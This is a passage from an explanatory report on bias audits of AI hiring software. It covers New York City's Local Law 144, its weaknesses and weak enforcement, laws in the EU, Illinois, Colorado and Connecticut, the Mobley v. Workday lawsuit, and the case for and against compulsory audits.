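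Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that, given these incentives, audits will not produce accountability on their own, and proposes specific standards for regulators to enforce. A fixed minimum scope would address the main weakness of the pymetrics audit, because clients could no longer negotiate to exclude the important questions. Clients could still look for a lenient auditor. A regulator could prevent that by charging vendors a fee and assigning the auditors itself, but it would need enough expertise to choose them well.

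Wilson and colleagues mention grants from governments or foundations as a neutral source of money. But an auditor with independent funding still needs access to the vendor's data. pymetrics had no power to edit or veto the study by Bommasani and colleagues, yet the study was possible only because the company volunteered its data. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that the researchers worry their findings could discourage other vendors from volunteering theirs. The researchers recommend a legal route to data for independent researchers, similar to the European rules that make large online platforms share data with academics.

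Amsterdam offers a partial model for such access. Data protection law prevented the city from giving journalists individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and returned the totals. This kept the records private and let outsiders choose what to test. However, the journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and when the city reran parts of the analysis, it could not fully reproduce its own results.

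## What do laws require, and have compulsory audits worked?

Amsterdam and pymetrics opened their models to outsiders, though no law required them to. In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, under Local Law 144. Few later laws have copied it, and most require notices and record-keeping instead of tests.

### What Local Law 144 measures

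An employer that relies on an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in New York City must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, the same figure the four-fifths rule uses. The city does not require the ratio to reach 80% or any other level, so an employer can publish a ratio of 30% and still comply.

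The audit covers sex, race and combinations of the two, so it would catch a tool that accepts only Black men and white women. It does not cover age, disability or pregnancy, or measure whether the tool selects the right people. An auditor could complete the calculation without learning what the tool was trained to predict, or whether prejudice shaped the training labels.

Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. That can hide a large gap, because employers often interview far fewer than half of their applicants. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants have scores that follow the same bell curve, except that group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower:

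| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 550 | 450 | 82% |
| Score in the top tenth | 122 | 78 | 64% |

An employer that interviews only the top tenth would publish the 82%.

The auditor also has a lot of discretion. The city's rules let an auditor omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, an auditor can also exclude particular time periods, as long as the published summary discloses the choice.

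### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 116 audits in 44 reports that 31 organizations had posted. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group.

The commonest defect was missing data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The auditors had to leave them out of the calculation. To see how much this could matter, suppose a tool selected s of the a applicants known to belong to a group, and x other applicants have no recorded group. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between these limits:

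s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 80%, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 53%. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 120%. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could be below 80% in the worst case. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to come from a single group. When they instead divided these applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure was 28%.

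The law also lets an auditor pool data from many employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and many of the figures were identical, so the four seem to have published the same underlying analysis. Such a pooled audit would have missed the pymetrics positions that failed for Black applicants.

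If real data are too scarce, the auditor may use "test data", as 16% of the reports did. At least one audit drew the applicants' scores from a random number generator, so its impact ratios gave no information about the tool.

Even so, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 80%. All of these low ratios were for racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not for sex alone. These groups are smaller, so their ratios vary more by chance. The 53% figure is also less alarming than it sounds because each audit contains many ratios. In an earlier, smaller collection, only nine of 386 ratios were below 80%. At that rate, an audit with 20 independent ratios would still have about a 38% chance of including a low one.

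### How many employers comply?

The smaller collection comes from Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). In the autumn of 2023, they asked 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and search for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
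| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study can't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. An employer that weighs the tool's score equally with an interview is exempt, even if another employer using the same software is covered. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it did not. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or has no such tool, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

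Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing one. A discrimination suit can cost far more, and a published ratio below 80% would help the plaintiff. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in Wright and colleagues' pilot removed a report that had shown two low ratios, though it may have stopped using the tool. The published audits probably look better than audits overall, so they are not a reliable guide to how fair hiring software is in general.

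In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 in its first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

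The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence and about the data. This is good evidence that the city's checks were superficial. But the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so neither check could find an employer that used a tool and published nothing.

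The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to research why complaints were so rare, or to commit to a full investigation of the problems the Comptroller had found. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, conducts these audits and produced the matching HireVue ones, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.)

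The complaints system is unlikely to work well even if every call gets through. A rejected applicant seldom knows whether a tool scored the application, or whether the employer gave the score enough weight for the law to apply.

### The rules elsewhere in December 2026

| Law | Main duties start | Bias test required? | Independent tester required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Yes, every year | Yes |
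| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | December 2027 | Yes, of the data | Not for most uses |
| Illinois, House Bill 3773 | January 2026 | No | No |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | January 2027 | No | No |
| Connecticut, Senate Bill 5 | October 2026, in stages | No, but a court may consider one | No |
| US federal discrimination law | Already in force | No | No |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing label bias. It classes software for hiring, credit scoring and university admissions as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers of such systems to check their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and correct them. The Act also allows providers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect bias, which could reduce the problem of missing records. But providers assess their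 own compliance for these uses, and the Act names no statistical test. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027.

In Illinois, House Bill 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act. Since January 2026, employers have had to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and the law forbids using it in a discriminatory way (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The ban covers discriminatory effects as well as intentions, and it names one proxy that employers may not use, the zip code. The law does not require employers to test their software, but the risk of liability gives them a reason to.

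Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the new law drops the duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments. Under the new law, as summarized in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must instead describe a tool's intended uses, the categories of its training data and its known limitations. The organization using the tool must tell people about it and explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and the person affected can ask for a human to review the decision.

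Some of this would help an auditor, although none of it is a bias test. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) entitles a rejected applicant to ask for the tool's name and version number. The applicant could use these to check whether a published audit covered that version. A description of the training data might also reveal a choice like predicting cost instead of illness, as the health-care algorithm did. The duties start on January 1, 2027, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay them.

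Connecticut does not require employers to test for bias, but testing can help them defend against a discrimination claim. Since October 2026, an employer accused of discrimination cannot defend itself by blaming an automated tool. According to the law firm Proskauer, a court may consider any tests for bias that the employer ran, including how good, how recent and how broad they were. BABL AI adds that the court may also consider the results and what the employer did about them, and that California has had similar rules since October 2025. ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* explains that the law contains no formal safe harbour, so a good test does not guarantee that the employer will win. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Connecticut's separate disclosure duties for employers apply only to systems deployed from October 2027.

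California's new privacy rules create another such incentive. From January 2027, larger businesses that let software make important decisions without human involvement must let people opt out or appeal to a human (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A tool used only to assess applicants for a job or a university place is exempt if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A business that claims the exemption would presumably want test results to support it.

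Federal policy has moved the other way. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The EEOC voted to rescind the four-fifths guidelines in December 2026. Local Law 144 depended partly on federal enforcement, because the city only requires employers to publish their ratios and leaves others to act on them. An employer that publishes a low ratio now has less to fear from federal investigators, so it has slightly less reason to hide the ratio but also much less pressure to improve. Applicants can still sue, and the largest such case tests how far these suits can proceed.

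### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said that employers using its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

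On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily certified an age-discrimination collective action against Workday. The certification allowed other applicants to be notified of the case and join it, but did not establish that discrimination had occurred. More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026, the court also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

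Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two documents that Workday filed on November 10, 2026. One opposes the plaintiffs' request to represent wider classes, which would add claims of race, sex and disability discrimination and, Workday says, include millions of applicants. The other asks Judge Lin to decertify the age collective. Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that decertification would split the collective into individual suits. Few people could afford to sue over a single rejected application. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

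The filings contain Workday's arguments, which the court has not yet ruled on, but they also include facts that Local Law 144 doesn't require audits to disclose. The case concerns three features. One compares résumés with job postings, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them using different training data, and each customer chooses whether to turn them on. Of the employers that the plaintiffs named in their declarations, 112 had turned on at least one of these features and nearly 500 had not. Job seekers in New York can't learn this when an audit is missing, but a court can compel a company to disclose it.

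Workday argues that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had turned a feature on. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Much better evidence would come from comparing the selection rates of older and younger applicants before and after an employer turned a feature on.

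The plaintiffs may not be able to make that comparison. According to Workday, the data they obtained include no ages, so their expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. The 15,000 people who joined the case can give their own ages, but a test also needs the ages of the applicants who were selected. A lawsuit can therefore fail, as many audits do, because nobody recorded the protected attribute. Lawsuits are also slow. This one will be four years old by the time of the hearing, and the software will have changed.

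### Should audits be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory audits is that voluntary ones mostly cover companies that expect to do well. Pymetrics volunteered its code and later its data, but a vendor that suspects its model is biased has little reason to do the same. Local Law 144 has at least made some results public. Without it, nobody outside the industry would have learned that auditors were using random scores or reusing one analysis for several employers.

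Compulsory audits may also discourage careless use of the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers stopped using them because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, since no law requires employers to audit their human recruiters, and Amsterdam found that its human caseworkers were biased too.

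Businesses object to the cost and timing of new rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that Colorado drafted detailed rules without estimating the cost of compliance, and asks for at least 12 months to prepare. Those rules do not require an audit, so the objection would be stronger against a law that did. The objection is reasonable for small employers, for whom a thorough audit can cost more than automation saves. A vendor with hundreds of clients can spread the cost, which suggests making vendors responsible for audits. New York made employers responsible, though they usually rent the software and can't see its training data.

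A more fundamental objection is that a narrow audit can reassure people without informing them. When the New York law took effect, some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias. Gerchick and colleagues found one vendor claiming that an audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version did not report how many applicants were in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result in green as "clear". An applicant who trusts such a summary may be worse off than one who has seen no audit. An employer may be worse off too, if the summary leads it to stop looking for problems.

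In practice, applicants can rarely read the figures for themselves, though the law's defenders could argue that they are free to. The Cornell students clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer in search of an audit and often ran out of time. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

Connecticut's approach avoids the false reassurance, because the other side in a lawsuit can attack a weak test. It also rewards an employer for acting on a bad result, whereas New York's law gives that employer a reason to hide it. But a test matters under this approach only if somebody sues, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to sue.

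Nobody yet knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues argue that the law's design makes this impossible to determine, because researchers can't tell which employers use the tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. So far, the evidence counts against this law more than against compulsory audits in general, because most of the law's defects have practical remedies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a standard format that identifies the tool's version, a ban on overwriting old audits, and tests for more protected groups. A legislature could also require auditors to use the employer's real cut-off instead of the median, and to describe the label the tool predicts.

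A register would still omit employers that consider themselves exempt. The city could require them to file a short statement naming the tool and explaining why the law does not apply. An inspector could then check the explanation, and an employer that used a tool and filed nothing would clearly be breaking the law.
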